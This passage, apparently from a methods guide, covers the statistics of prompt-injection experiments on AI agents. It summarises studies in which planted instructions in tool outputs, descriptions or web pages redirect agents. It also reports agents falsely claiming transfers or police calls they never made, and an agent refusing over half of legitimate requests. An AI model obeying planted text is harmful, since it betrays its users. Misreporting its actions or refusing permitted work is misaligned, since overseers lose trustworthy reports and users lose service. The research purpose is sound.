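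A correlation of 0.05 may be too low. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, measured how much clustering increased the standard errors on three language-model benchmarks. It multiplied them by 3.05 on DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, by 1.88 on a set of maths problems that each appear in ten languages, and by 1.10 on a set of exam questions. Those ratios work out to correlations of very roughly 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. Questions about the same passage may be more alike than runs with the same attack wording, so a pilot is a better guide to the correlation than these benchmarks.

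### Which runs to cluster

The design effect of 6.95 applies to persuasion style, because every wording belongs to just one style, but not to location. Each wording appears equally often in reviews, notices and event listings, so a strong wording raises all three success rates and cancels out when locations are compared. With 800 runs per location, the standard error of the difference between two locations stays at about √(2 × 0.16 / 800), or 2.0 percentage points.

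*Power Analysis for Conjoint Experiments* (Schuessler and Freitag, 2020) similarly shows that forced-choice studies of people don't need to cluster standard errors by respondent, since each respondent sees profiles with many different levels. But *Package {cjoint}* clusters by default, and *What Catches the Eye?* (2026), a conjoint study of infographics, applies the design effect to participants who made about 12 choices each. If a team testing agents copies this default and clusters by model or session but not by wording, it will miss the dependence among trials that share a wording, which matters most for estimating style effects.

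However, location might matter a lot for some wordings and not at all for others, in which case the average effect depends on which wordings the team happened to write. *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* (Abadie, Athey and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with simulated data from 100 clusters of about 1,000 observations each. Treatment was random within every cluster, but it raised the outcome in half of the clusters and lowered it in the other half. The clustered standard error was 0.100, compared with 0.004 for the ordinary one.

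The ordinary standard error was correct in that example because the data included every cluster in the population. If the 100 clusters had been a small sample from a much larger population, the clustered standard error would have been correct. Abadie and colleagues conclude that the choice depends on how the researchers sampled the clusters and assigned the treatment, and can't be made from the data alone.

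The same question applies to user tasks. Zhu and colleagues tested every condition on the same 20 software projects and calculated their standard errors as if all 1,917 runs were independent. The resulting intervals are reasonable for conclusions about those 20 projects but probably too narrow for software projects in general. For example, the 45.5% success rate for running a project's tests has a published interval of 41.1% to 50.0%. With 24 runs per project, a within-project correlation of 0.1 would make the interval about 1.8 times as wide, or roughly 37% to 54%. That is still far above the 8.6% for fixing a bug, so the main finding would hold, but the much smaller effect of phrasing might not.

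### Clustered errors, random intercepts and too few wordings

One standard way to allow for clusters is to use a clustered standard error. It adds up, within each wording, how far the outcomes fall above or below the regression's predictions. If a wording's outcomes mostly fall on the same side of the predictions, its total is far from zero and the standard error grows.

A mixed-effects model instead gives each wording its own baseline, called a random intercept, and assumes that these baselines follow a normal distribution. Guerra and colleagues included a random intercept for each fabricated page, and differences between pages accounted for 37% of the variation that their six factors left unexplained. A random intercept allows some pages or wordings to be stronger than others, but letting an attribute's effect vary between them also requires a random slope.

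Both methods become unreliable with few clusters, because they have to estimate how much wordings vary from a handful of examples. Clustered standard errors then tend to be too small. The simplest remedy is to calculate one success rate per wording and compare the five authority rates with the five plain ones in an ordinary t-test. To account for the small number of wordings, this test requires a difference of 2.31 standard errors, instead of 1.96, for significance at the 5% level. With only three wordings per style, a permutation test, which reshuffles the style labels, can't reach that level. There are only 20 ways to divide six wordings into two groups of three, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 0.1.

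Estimates of how much random intercepts vary can look more precise than they are when there are few groups. Feffer and colleagues estimated this variation across three types of harm and across five target models. A typical change in the type of harm multiplied the odds of success by 1.24, and a typical change of model multiplied them by 1.31, so they concluded that the two choices matter nearly equally. But even if they had measured each group perfectly, the true standard deviation could plausibly be from 0.5 to 6 times an estimate based on three groups, and from 0.6 to 2.9 times one based on five. These data are not enough to tell which choice matters more, or whether the two are close.

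### The effects that 2,400 runs can detect

An experiment's power is the probability that it will find an effect of a given size statistically significant. At the usual 5% threshold, an estimate has to be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For 80% power, the true effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors beyond that, so that chance pulls the estimate below the threshold only 20% of the time. The smallest reliably detectable effect is therefore about 2.8 standard errors:

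| Wordings per style | Runs per wording | Design effect | Standard error | Detectable effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 (a new one for every run) | 1 | 1 | 2.3 points | 6.5 points |
| 20 | 30 | 2.45 | 3.6 points | 10 points |
| 5 | 120 | 6.95 | 6.1 points | 17 points |
| 5, with 24,000 runs in total | 1,200 | 60.95 | 5.7 points | 16 points |

The 17 points are slightly optimistic, because the stricter t-test raises the figure to between 19 and 20.

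Ten times as many runs barely help if the wordings stay the same. With n runs and k wordings per style, and a baseline success rate of p, the squared standard error is

2 × p × (1 − p) × [ρ / k + (1 − ρ) / n]

Extra runs shrink only the term that contains n. Once that term is small, the team has to write more wordings to make the estimate more precise. Twenty wordings with 2,400 runs give a more precise estimate than five wordings with 24,000 runs.

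Matched sets of texts, which the team already needs to keep tone and style apart, can also reduce the standard error. Miller recommends comparing models question by question, since a question that is hard for one model is usually hard for another. Similarly, a base text that often succeeds when it invokes authority may also often succeed as a plain request. If the correlation between the two versions' success rates is 0.5, comparing them in pairs reduces the standard error with five wordings from 6.1 to 6.1 × √(1 − 0.5) = 4.3 points.

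### Planning the sample size

Conjoint researchers rarely plan their sample sizes explicitly, according to Schuessler and Freitag. Their formulas require only the expected effect size, because the overall success rate in a forced choice is always 50%. A team that tests agents by scoring single profiles also needs to estimate the baseline success rate, and ρ if it reuses wordings.

Miller's formula for comparing two language models on the same questions is closer to what an agent team needs:

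n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ²_A / K_A + σ²_B / K_B) / δ²

Here n is the number of questions, δ is the difference to detect, and ω² is the variance, across questions, of the true difference between the models. σ²_A and σ²_B measure how much each model's score varies when it answers the same question again, and K_A and K_B are the numbers of repeats. In an agent study, wordings replace questions and styles replace models.

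In one of Miller's examples with 198 questions, asking each question ten times instead of once reduces the detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. By the same formula, unlimited repeats would reduce it only to 6.6. Miller also warns against removing noise by lowering the model's temperature, a setting that controls how random its output is, because this changes the behaviour under study and can make questions differ more from one another. In one example, the variance between questions triples.

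A small pilot can estimate the baseline and ρ. Suppose 20 wordings are run 30 times each, and their success rates average 20% with a standard deviation of 11.4 percentage points, or a variance of 0.013. Chance alone would produce a variance of about (0.2 × 0.8) / 30 = 0.16 / 30 = 0.005. The remaining 0.008 is real variation between wordings, and dividing it by 0.16 gives a ρ of 0.05. Software such as *evalci* (2026), a Python library for evaluating language models, can do the clustered calculations.

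The planned sample must also be larger if the team tests several effects, because this calls for a stricter significance threshold. In a worked example from *Analysis and sample-size determination for 2^K audit experiments with binary response* (2025), the stricter threshold raised the required sample from 720 observations to 1,056. A team may not need every planned run, however, if it checks the results as they arrive and stops once the evidence is strong enough. Molitor and colleagues simulated conjoint studies using a method that allows this, and for moderate effects it often reduced the sample by more than a quarter. A team testing agents this way should spread all its wordings across the early runs, or it may stop after testing only a few of them.

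### Interactions need more runs

Suppose the team wants to know whether authority helps more on the front page than in reviews. It has to compare two differences, authority minus plain in each location. Four styles and three locations make 12 combinations with 200 runs each, and this question uses four of them. The naive standard error is

√(4 × 0.16 / 200) = 0.057, or 5.7 points.

The smallest detectable interaction is about 16 points, compared with 6.5 points for a main effect with independent runs. Estimating the interaction as precisely as the main effect would take six times as many runs. *What Catches the Eye?* uses the more familiar rule of four times the sample, which is correct when the second attribute has two levels. The multiple is larger here because the second attribute has three levels and the runs in event listings don't contribute to this comparison.

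The design effect for style doesn't inflate this figure, because the same wordings appear in both locations and their general strength cancels out when the locations are compared. The figure would be too small if the effect of location varied from one wording to another.

### Low success rates in newer models

At a baseline of 2%, the naive standard error for two styles with 600 runs each falls from 2.3 points to 0.8. That looks like an improvement, but the detectable effect of 2.3 points is now larger than the baseline itself. The number of independent runs needed to detect a doubling of the success rate grows quickly as the baseline falls:

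| Success rates compared | Runs needed per style |
|---|---|
| 20% and 40% | 79 |
| 2% and 4% | about 1,140 |
| 0.5% and 1% | about 4,670 |

At the 0.5% success rate for Claude Opus 4.5 in the public competition described earlier, 600 runs would produce about three successes. The normal approximation behind the formulas above fails with so few successes, so the team should use an exact test. It should also check which wordings succeeded, because a single strong one could easily account for all the successes.

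Zhu and colleagues ran into this problem when they repeated part of their experiment with other agents, using models released by April 2026. Without standing instructions, the overall success rate was 22.6% for Codex with GPT-5.4, but 7.7% for the same model in an agent called OpenCode and 6.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code. They describe the ordering of the phrasings as similarly stable across agents, but their numbers don't support this. The chatty phrasing had a lower success rate than the baseline in Codex (20.6% against 24.2%), but a higher one, by a single successful attack in each case, in OpenCode (8.2% against 7.5%) and Claude Code (6.5% against 5.9%).

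The Claude Code experiment was too small to show whether terse requests lower the success rate. In the main experiment, they lowered it by about a fifth. Detecting a relative reduction that size from Claude Code's 5.9% would take more than 5,000 runs per phrasing, and the Claude Code experiment had 153.

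## Recording compromise, exposure and the conditions of each run

When only one attack in twenty works, a scorer that mistakes 5% of the failed attacks for successes nearly doubles the measured success rate. A team that records only success or failure also can't tell why an attack failed. The agent may have read the planted text and ignored it, stopped before reaching it, lacked the skill for the task, or crashed.

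### Three ways to define a success

Studies of agents mostly define compromise in one of three ways. Some count a single early step, such as the click in *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*. Others, such as AgentDojo, count only completion of the attacker's whole goal. The rest use a language model, called a judge model, to classify from the transcript whether the agent complied.

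Suppose the library site contains a planted instruction to open a novel's page and put a green star there. The agent opens the page, can't find the star button and gives up. This counts as a success by the first definition and a failure by the second, and a judge could score it as either. For comparing persuasion styles, the early step is usually the better outcome to measure, because style can affect whether the agent obeys but has little effect on whether it finds the button. If half of the agents that obey finish the task, a 20-point effect on clicks becomes a 10-point effect on completed goals, even though the agents are just as easy to persuade. A team that logs every step can report both outcomes, as long as it names the main one in advance.

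Scores should depend on the agent's actions, because its own account of them is unreliable. In *SEA*, He, Han and colleagues (2026) had a language model play a con artist who messages personal agents with access to simulated bank accounts and passwords. They counted an attack as successful only if the tool logs showed an unauthorised transfer or a leak of sensitive information. The agents often claimed to have done things, such as transferring money or calling the police, without using any tool. Claude Opus 4.6 made 195 such claims in 160 tasks. A judge that saw only the conversation could count a transfer that never happened as a compromise, or a police call that never happened as a defence.

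Scoring programs also make errors. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) counted a run as compromised if the attacker's target, such as an email address, appeared in the arguments of a tool that takes actions such as sending email. The scoring program originally also counted any run in which the target appeared anywhere in the transcript and the agent used such a tool for any purpose. The planted text itself contains the target, so an agent that read it, ignored it and then sent the user's own email would have counted as compromised. Rashidi found and corrected five false successes. Runs without an attack couldn't have revealed this bug, because the target never appears in them. A planted text that mentions the target but asks for nothing would have been a better test.

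### Errors by a judge model

A judge model's sensitivity is the share of real successes that it recognises, and its specificity is the share of real failures that it recognises. With a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, a true success rate of p produces a measured rate of

0.90 × p + 0.05 × (1 − p) = 0.05 + 0.85 × p

The 0.05 cancels when the team subtracts one level's rate from another's, but the factor of 0.85 remains. True rates of 20% and 30% are measured as 22% and 30.5%, so a 10-point effect shrinks to 8.5 points. Dividing the measured effect by 0.85 corrects the bias but also divides the standard error by 0.85, so the team still loses precision.

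In *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues (2026) derive the equivalent correction for human respondents. If respondents give the wrong answer with probability τ, whichever answer is right, the estimated average marginal component effect (AMCE) is the true effect multiplied by 1 − 2τ. When they replicated eight conjoint studies and repeated one question in each, respondents made the same choice both times in only about 77% of cases. At 75% agreement, τ is about 0.15, and the estimated effects are about 30% too small.

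This correction is for scoring errors, not for disagreement between an agent's reruns. Clayton and colleagues assume that each person has a fixed preference and sometimes misreports it. If an agent clicks in three out of ten identical runs, its probability of clicking is around 30%, and the variation isn't measurement error. Judging the same transcript twice reveals some scoring errors, but a judge can make the same mistake both times, so the team also needs transcripts labelled by people.

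He and colleagues had two PhD students label 100 conversations to check two measures scored by a judge model. The judge's chance-corrected agreement with the students was 0.86 for whether the agent recognised the attack and 0.79 for the number of false claims of action. The students agreed with each other only slightly better (0.91 and 0.83). This is reassuring, but correcting for the judge's errors requires its sensitivity and specificity separately, which a single agreement score doesn't provide. When successes are rare, 100 random transcripts may include only a handful, so the team should label extra transcripts that the judge scored as successes and weight them to account for the oversampling.

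Judge error rates that differ between levels are more dangerous, because they can show an effect where none exists. Suppose authority texts and plain requests both succeed 2% of the time. The judge correctly flags 90% of the successes for both, but it also wrongly flags 5% of the failed plain requests and 10% of the failed authority texts. The measured success rates are then 6.7% and 11.6%, an apparent effect of almost 5 points. Clayton and colleagues found no systematic link between attribute levels and people's reliability in realistic surveys, but that finding is not evidence about judge models. The team should check the judge's error rates for each level, and show the judge only the tool calls if those are enough to determine the outcome.

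Judges can also react to details that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the evidence. Bounite and Iklassov (2026), in *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, asked seven judge models to allow, block or escalate 98 proposed tool calls, with the same evidence presented in several orders. Six judges changed their decision on 17% to 91% of the calls, and the seventh, Gemini 3.8 Flash, on 7%. Asking a judge three times, with the evidence in random orders, and accepting only unanimous answers cut contradictions between two evaluations from 3–47% of calls to 0–2%, but left 5–65% of calls without a verdict. These judges were approving actions rather than scoring attacks, but both tasks involve reading a bundle of evidence.

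### Failed attacks that don't show resistance

An agent can seem resistant to attacks because it is not very capable. In TRAP, for example, attacks on LLaMA 4 Maverick succeeded 17% of the time, a low rate, but the agent completed only 22% of its user tasks. If attacks could succeed only in runs where the agent was able to do its task, the success rates in those runs would be 77% for LLaMA and 15% for GPT-5. That assumption is extreme, since an agent can click on a planted link long before it fails at its task, but the published rates still leave LLaMA's real susceptibility very uncertain.

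Task completion can't serve as a general correction either. Bounite and Iklassov ran seven agents on Agent Security Bench, whose 400 cases each offer an agent two legitimate tools and one attacker's tool with planted instructions in its description. The agent built on Mistral-Nemo-12B completed only 2.3% of its tasks, yet about 30% of the attacks on it succeeded, because a single call to the attacker's tool was enough.

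Some agents avoid attacks by refusing many requests, including legitimate ones. When He and colleagues added a safety prompt to GPT-5.4, the con artist succeeded in only 0.6% of the Chinese-language tasks, but the agent also refused 55% of legitimate requests from the user's real contacts.

Others stop acting. Bounite and Iklassov tested defences that add text to the agent's input, such as a warning around the user's task. Four reductions in attack success passed their strictest test, and in these, 35% to 69% of the stopped attacks ended without a tool call. The 69% comes from Mistral-Nemo-12B, which used a tool in 95% of cases without the warning and 41% with it. Among the cases where it used a tool, the attack success rate (ASR) fell from 33% to 12%, so the warning probably also helped it resist. But that comparison isn't randomised, because the warning changed which cases the agent acted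 on.

A benchmark can record a crashed run as perfectly secure. In four of the study's runs, the software rejected every request because of a formatting problem, and the benchmark reported an ASR of 0%. Partial failures are harder to spot. With a defence that puts markers around the user's task, the software rejected 71 of Mistral-Nemo-12B's 400 cases, and the benchmark counted them all as failed attacks. The resulting ASR was 30.0%, almost the same as without the defence, but it was 36.5% among the 329 cases that ran properly.

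Bounite and Iklassov give such runs a third verdict, inconclusive. Dropping them can still bias a comparison if the rejected cases differ from the rest, so it is best to also report the range of possible ASRs. Here the ASR would be 30.0% if all 71 missing attacks had failed and 47.8% if they had all succeeded.

### Separating exposure from resistance

An attack can also fail because the agent never reads the planted text. Rashidi tested this with GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, on 20 scenarios such as checking the week's meetings. Each scenario had a planned sequence of three tools, and the planted text appeared in the output of one of them:

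| Position of the planted text | Never reached it | Read it and resisted | Complied | ASR, all runs | ASR, exposed runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First tool call | 2 | 6 | 12 | 12/20 (60%) | 12/18 (67%) |
| Second tool call | 13 | 3 | 4 | 4/20 (20%) | 4/7 (57%) |
| Third tool call | 13 | 5 | 2 | 2/20 (10%) | 2/7 (29%) |

Most of the drop in ASR from 60% to 20% comes from lower exposure. An agent looking for the week's meetings checked the calendar and answered without opening the contact list, which contained the planted text. If exposed runs at the second call had complied as often as those at the first, the ASR would still have fallen to 23%.

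Comparing all runs shows where planted text does the most damage to agents doing these tasks. It is also the fair comparison, because the same 20 scenarios appear at each position. Comparing only the exposed runs measures how readily the agent obeys planted text it has read, which is more useful to someone who trains the model or whose agents always read both outputs.

But the second comparison is no longer randomised. The 18 exposed runs at the first call cover nearly all the scenarios, while the seven at the second cover only those in which the agent kept working longer. Three of the four successes at the second call were in file tasks, where the agent usually has to find a file before reading it. In those tasks, attacks succeeded slightly more often at the second call (three of four runs) than at the first (two of four). The gap between 67% and 57% therefore mixes the effect of position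 with differences between tasks, and with so few runs it could easily be chance.

Rashidi suggests that harmless tool outputs early in a run might make the agent more committed to its task and so more resistant later, but acknowledges that the selection of longer tasks could produce the same pattern. The pattern may also be due to chance, since an exact test on the exposed runs gives p = 0.18 even between the first and third positions.

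Restricting the analysis to exposed runs is much safer for comparing persuasion styles at a single location. The agent decides whether to open the contact list before it reads the text there, so the style can't affect exposure. In the study's side comparison of four framings at the first tool call, one or two of the 20 runs with each framing were unexposed. Style could affect exposure if the agent sees part of the text earlier, for example in a search preview.

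To compare locations fairly among exposed runs, a team can first run each task several times without an attack and keep only the tasks in which the agent reliably reads both locations. It can also write tasks that require the agent to read both, as in the library study.

The team also has to measure exposure accurately. Rashidi mostly inferred it from the number of tool calls, so an agent that made two calls counted as having read the second tool's output. But agents don't always follow the planned order, and in one successful attack at the third position, the agent had made only two calls. In five combinations of scenario and position, a bug kept the planted text out of the tool's output, and the published counts treat these runs as unexposed. Searching the model's input for the planted text would have caught both problems.

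Claude Haiku 4.5 complied in none of its runs. At the first position, it used no tools in nine of the 20 runs and so never read the text, and it resisted the text in the other 11. These results don't support Rashidi's prediction that Haiku's ASR would move towards GPT-4o-mini's 60% if it had to use its tools every time. If Haiku complied in two thirds of exposed runs, as GPT-4o-mini did, the chance of 11 refusals in a row would be less than 1 in 100,000. But 11 runs are too few to show that Haiku is immune, since its true rate when exposed could be as high as 24%.

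### Settings that nobody chose

An outcome can depend on software details unrelated to the attack. Agent Security Bench combines its tool names in a Python set, whose order depends on the hash seed, a random number that Python normally draws each time the program starts. The seed therefore determines whether the agent sees the attacker's tool first or last.

Bounite and Iklassov found that two runs with the same seed on the same server gave identical verdicts on all 400 cases. Changing the seed changed up to 17% of the verdicts for an agent built on Llama-3.1-8B, but its attack success rate moved by at most 5 points because changes in opposite directions largely cancelled. The seed affected verdicts only by changing the order of the tools. In the 5,439 comparisons where two seeds happened to produce the same order, the verdict never changed.

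Sorting the tools by name makes their order repeatable but not neutral. The names of the benchmark's attacker tools start with capital letters, which computers usually sort before lower-case ones, so the attacker's tool always comes first. Reversing the sorted list lowered the ASR for Llama-3.1-8B by almost 19 points, from 48.2% to 29.5%. The ASR changed by at least 6.5 points for two other agents and by at most 2.5 points for the remaining four.

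A factorial experiment can easily have the same fault. If a team names its files after the levels they contain, and the software lists those files alphabetically among harmless ones, authority texts will tend to appear near the top and urgency texts near the bottom. An effect of list position would then look like an effect of persuasion style.

Bounite and Iklassov propose a test, called TARE, for whether such settings could explain a reported effect. The team runs both versions of the agent, with and without the defence, under two different seeds. It then counts the verdicts that change with the seed in each version and adds the two shares to get the attribution margin. For one defence on Llama-3.1-8B, which repeats the user's task after every tool output, the seed changed 59 of 400 verdicts without the defence and 44 with it:

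(59 + 44) / 400 = 25.8 points

The defence lowered the ASR by 4.5 points under one seed and 1.8 under the other, far less than the margin. The test attributes an effect to the defence only if the effect exceeds the margin under both seeds. Each changed verdict can move the ASR by at most one case in 400, so an effect larger than the margin would keep its direction even if every change went against it. This holds for any setting that changes no more verdicts than the measured settings did.

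The margin is useful when someone with a stake in the result may have picked the seed. It is far too strict for routine use, because random changes mostly cancel. On another agent, the same defence lowered the ASR by 18.5 and 16.0 points but still failed the test, because both reductions were smaller than the margin of 21.0.

Randomising the order works better. The software shuffles the tools separately for each case and records the random key that produced the shuffle. Averaged over 12 keys, the ASR for Llama-3.1-8B was 38.1%, between the two sorted results. A fixed order would have given the same ASR on every rerun, so repeats could not have revealed that the result depended on the order. Shuffling each case separately also prevents one random draw from affecting many cases. With a single seed for the whole run, the variance of the ASR was 1.7 times what independent cases would produce,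 compared with 0.9 times for separate shuffles.

Both versions in a comparison should use the same shuffles, so that the general effect of order cancels. In a test planned in advance with eight new keys, the defence that had failed the margin test on Llama-3.1-8B lowered the ASR under every key, by 4.8 points on average. An authority text and its matched plain request should share an order for the same reason. If real attackers can choose their position in the list, however, the team should treat position as an attribute and vary it deliberately.

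### Session resets and reruns

Starting a fresh session for every run meets the no-carryover condition only if the reset also clears browser cookies, files and the agent's stored memory. An agent that saves a note about a suspicious review may resist every later attack, and one that saves the attacker's request as a user preference may comply in later runs without reading a new attack. Randomising the run order spreads these effects across the levels, but the estimate then describes an agent with an unusual history of attacks.

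Some studies deliberately carry the history forward. In *The amplifier effect of artificial agents in social contagion*, Feng, Hitz and colleagues (2025) gave five language models conjoint questions about energy policies and messaging apps that people had already answered. Each model's earlier answers stayed in its input through all 14 questions, as a person would remember theirs. The models adopted a policy or an app at lower levels of support from friends than people did. Removing the earlier answers for two of the models changed the estimates only slightly.

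That design makes sense for a comparison with people, but its robustness doesn't extend to attacks. Spotting a planted instruction might make a model suspicious of the next question, while choosing a messaging app gives it no reason to be. A team studying agents with memory should randomly assign whole sequences of attacks, start each sequence from the same stored memory, and treat the runs within a sequence as one cluster.

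Identical runs can give different results even after a perfect reset. On Agent Security Bench, Bounite and Iklassov found that identical reruns through commercial services changed 13.8% of the verdicts for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 8.1% for Gemini 4 Argon. In another benchmark, two servers running the same open model with the same settings disagreed on 116 of 397 cases. A team that runs all its authority texts on one server and all its plain requests on another could therefore mistake a difference between servers for an effect of style. Results can vary even with the temperature set to zero. In one of Rashidi's scenarios, GPT-4o-mini made no tool calls in one zero-temperature run and three in another.

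He and colleagues repeated six combinations of model and attack setting three times each. The standard deviation of the ASR across the repeats ranged from 0 to 11.5 points and averaged 7.1. These deviations are large, but the samples were tiny. The published figures fit about ten tasks in three of the combinations and six in the others, so a standard deviation of 5.8 or 9.6 points can mean that just one task ended differently in one of the three repeats. Over the benchmark's 160 Chinese-language tasks, the same instability would produce a standard deviation of roughly 1.5 to 3 points.

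Even small variation between runs can matter for close rankings. GPT-6 had the lowest ASR of the models without a safety prompt or special training, at 16.9% against 18.1% for GPT-5.4. That gap is only two tasks out of 160 and could easily reverse in a rerun. Repeating a random subset of runs with nothing changed is an inexpensive way to measure this variation before interpreting small effects.

### What to log for every run

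A team can check for most of these problems after the experiment, but only if it saved the necessary details at the time:

| Part of the log | What to record | Problem it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Assignment | Attack profile, wording, base text, user task, and the random numbers that selected them | Levels that occur together; missing combinations |
| Model and software | Exact model version, server or provider, temperature, code version | Silent updates; differences between servers |
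| Order and time | Order of tools, pages and other listed items; hash seed; run number and start time | Position effects; drift during the experiment |
| Starting state | Session number, and a check that memory, files and test site match the original copy | Carryover from earlier runs |
| Exposure | Every point at which the planted text entered the model's input, and the number of copies | Unexposed runs; delivery bugs |
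| Actions | Every tool call with its arguments and output, and everything the agent wrote | Imaginary actions; scoring errors |
| Outcomes | First step towards the attacker's goal, completed goal, completed user task | Partial compliance; incapacity |
| Scoring | Scorer version, order of the evidence, each verdict, and any human label | Judge errors that differ between levels |
| Ending | Normal finish, refusal, no tool call, time-out, crash or rejected request | Inaction or technical failure counted as resistance |

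## Estimating interactions between style, location, task and model

Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, planted the same text either in a tool's output or in its description. Across 13 models, moving the text from the output to the description lowered the average attack success rate by only 6 percentage points. But the rate for Gemini-3-Flash rose from 8.8% to 74.6%, while the rate for GPT-4.1 fell from 54.9% to 6.8%. Location and model interact, so the average effect of location does not describe its effect on either of these models.

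### A difference of differences

An interaction is the difference between an attribute's effects at two levels of another attribute. In the invented library figures used earlier, averaged over the two user tasks, authority raises the success rate from 25% to 40% in reviews and lowers it from 25% to 20% on the front page. Subtracting the review effect (+15 points) from the front-page effect (−5 points) gives an interaction of −20 points.

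*Causal Interaction* (Imai, 2015) shows that the same number can also be read as the effect of changing two features together minus the effects of changing each alone. Changing a plain request in a review to an authority text on the front page changes the success rate by −5 points. Adding authority alone changes it by +15, and moving the plain request to the front page changes it by 0, so the difference is −5 − 15 − 0 = −20 points. The first reading helps a team see where authority is dangerous, and the second helps it see whether two features reinforce each other. However, the second reading requires a baseline, here a plain request in a review, and the choice of baseline can change which combination looks unusual.

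### Comparing combinations without a reference level

Adding urgency to the library example shows the problem:

| | Review | Front page | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Authority | 40% | 20% | 30% |
| Urgency | 10% | 30% | 20% |
| Average | 25% | 25% | 25% |

With plain requests and reviews as the reference levels, urgency on the front page has an interaction of +20 points, and authority in reviews has an interaction of zero. With plain requests and the front page as the reference levels, urgency on the front page has an interaction of zero, and authority in reviews has an interaction of +20 points. Both zeros come from the choice of reference levels and not from the data, because any combination that contains a reference level has an interaction of zero by construction.

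Egami and Imai (2019), in *Causal Interaction in Factorial Experiments*, propose the average marginal interaction effect (AMIE) to avoid this. It subtracts each attribute's average effect, the AMCE, instead of its effect at the reference level:

AMIE = effect of changing both attributes − AMCE of the first − AMCE of the second

Switching from a plain request in a review to authority in the same place adds 15 points. Authority's AMCE is 5 and the location hasn't changed, so the AMIE is 10, meaning the combination adds 10 points more than the AMCEs predict. Switching from the same baseline to urgency on the front page adds 5 points. Urgency's AMCE is −5 and the AMCE of location is 0, so the AMIE is also 10.

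The value of a single AMIE still depends on the reference levels, but the gap between any two AMIEs does not. If the team uses authority on the front page as the reference, both values become 20 points. Each combination has an actual success rate and a rate predicted from its row and column averages. An AMIE is the actual rate minus the predicted rate for one combination, minus the same difference for the reference combination. Changing the reference therefore shifts every AMIE by the same amount and does not change their ranking.

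Like the AMCE, the AMIE depends on how the team weights the levels, and every combination needs some chance of occurring. If there are no ordinary interactions, all AMIEs are also zero, so a joint test for any interaction gives the same answer with either definition. Egami and Imai also warn that the AMIE is of little use for finding the best combination. A team that wants the strongest attack should compare success rates instead.

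### Percentage points and odds can disagree

An interaction can exist on one scale but not on another. Suppose authority raises the success rate from 10% to 25% on the front page and from 25% to 50% in reviews. The effects are 15 and 25 percentage points, so the interaction is 10 points. But the odds triple in both places, from 1/9 to 1/3 on the front page and from 1/3 to 1 in reviews. A logistic regression would correctly give an interaction of zero, because it measures interactions as ratios of odds.

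Percentage points are the better scale for deciding where to put a defence, since 25 extra successes per hundred attacks do more damage than 15. But a feature can't lower a model's attack success rate by 10 points if only 1% of attacks succeed, so some interaction in points is almost inevitable when models differ greatly in vulnerability. The odds ratio helps show whether the feature's effect differs between models by more than their baseline rates explain.

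*Estimating Heterogeneous Causal Effects of High-Dimensional Treatments* (2022) includes all two-way interactions in a logistic model but defines its effects in probabilities. The choice of scale doesn't matter much when an attribute helps attacks in one setting and hurts them in another. An increase in probability is also an increase in odds, so the two effects have opposite signs whichever scale is used.

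### Two meanings of "main effect"

Regression software can report quite different main effects from the same data, depending on how the analyst codes the levels. Take only the plain requests and authority texts from the library example. The 0-and-1 variables used earlier, known as baseline coding, give

success rate = 25 + 15 × authority + 0 × front page − 20 × authority × front page

The 15 is the effect of authority in reviews, because the front-page variable is zero there. With sum-to-zero coding, each variable is −½ for one level and +½ for the other:

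success rate = 27.5 + 5 × authority − 10 × front page − 20 × authority × front page

The 5 is now the average effect of authority over both locations. The coefficient for the front page has changed from 0 to −10, although both equations fit all four success rates exactly. *Regression-based causal inference with factorial experiments* (2021) treats every main effect as a weighted average of conditional effects, so baseline coding amounts to putting all the weight on one setting.

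Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues (2026), in *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*, gave OpenAI models 164 programming problems under 27 conditions, which crossed three output formats (free, JSON or XML) with three personas and three degrees of urgency. With no constraints, GPT-4o-mini solved 73.8% of the problems, and asking for JSON alone raised this to 79.3%. But it solved 75.4% on average over the nine conditions that asked for JSON, compared with 78.1% over the nine with a free format. Asking for JSON therefore raised the share of problems solved by 5.5 points at the baseline but lowered it by 2.7 points on average. The paper calls both kinds of difference main effects.

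Jadhav and colleagues then predicted the score for a combination of format, persona and urgency by adding up their separate effects, and compared the prediction with the actual score. For JSON with an expert persona and moderate urgency, the prediction was 85.4% and GPT-4o-mini scored 73.2%. They call the gap of −12.2 points a three-way interaction and describe it as degradation. The gap also includes the three two-way interactions, because the prediction leaves those out too.

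The word "degradation" is also misleading, because the eight combinations of three constraints averaged 78.4% (calculated from the published scores), which is better than the 73.8% with no constraints. The gains from individual constraints did not add up as expected when the constraints were combined.

Much of the gap comes from using the unconstrained prompt as the reference. That score enters the formula twice, so if chance made it 3 points too low, all eight interactions would look 6 points worse. For the combination with the largest gap, predicting from the averages instead gives 75.4 + 77.8 + 78.7 − 2 × 78.5 = 74.9%, where 78.5% is the average over all conditions. The shortfall shrinks from 12.2 points to 1.7, and these predictions are off by at most 2.2 points for every combination of three constraints. The unusual scores are mostly those with one constraint or none.

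Both analyses are valid, and a developer who starts from a bare prompt may reasonably want the first. But an analyst who claims that features "combine badly" needs to state which effects they added up.

### Are TRAP's best pairings interactions?

*It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* lists five pairings of persuasion principle and manipulation method as the most effective. Four combine social proof or consistency with either an adversarial suffix or fake reasoning steps, and the fifth combines social proof with many-shot conditioning. The paper discusses these pairings as interactions, but each combines a principle and a method that already did well separately.

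Adding the main effects predicts a pair's success rate if there is no interaction. Social proof succeeded in 31.9% of runs and adversarial suffixes in 30.7%, against an overall rate of 25.1%, so the prediction for the pair is 31.9 + 30.7 − 25.1 = 37.5%. The paper reports that each of the top pairings accounted for about 4–5% of all 948 successes, which is 38 to 47 successes in 108 runs, or a success rate of 35% to 44%. The prediction falls inside that range, as do those for the other four pairings (36% to 37%). Even an actual rate of 44% would be only about 1.4 standard errors above the prediction, so the published shares don't establish an interaction.

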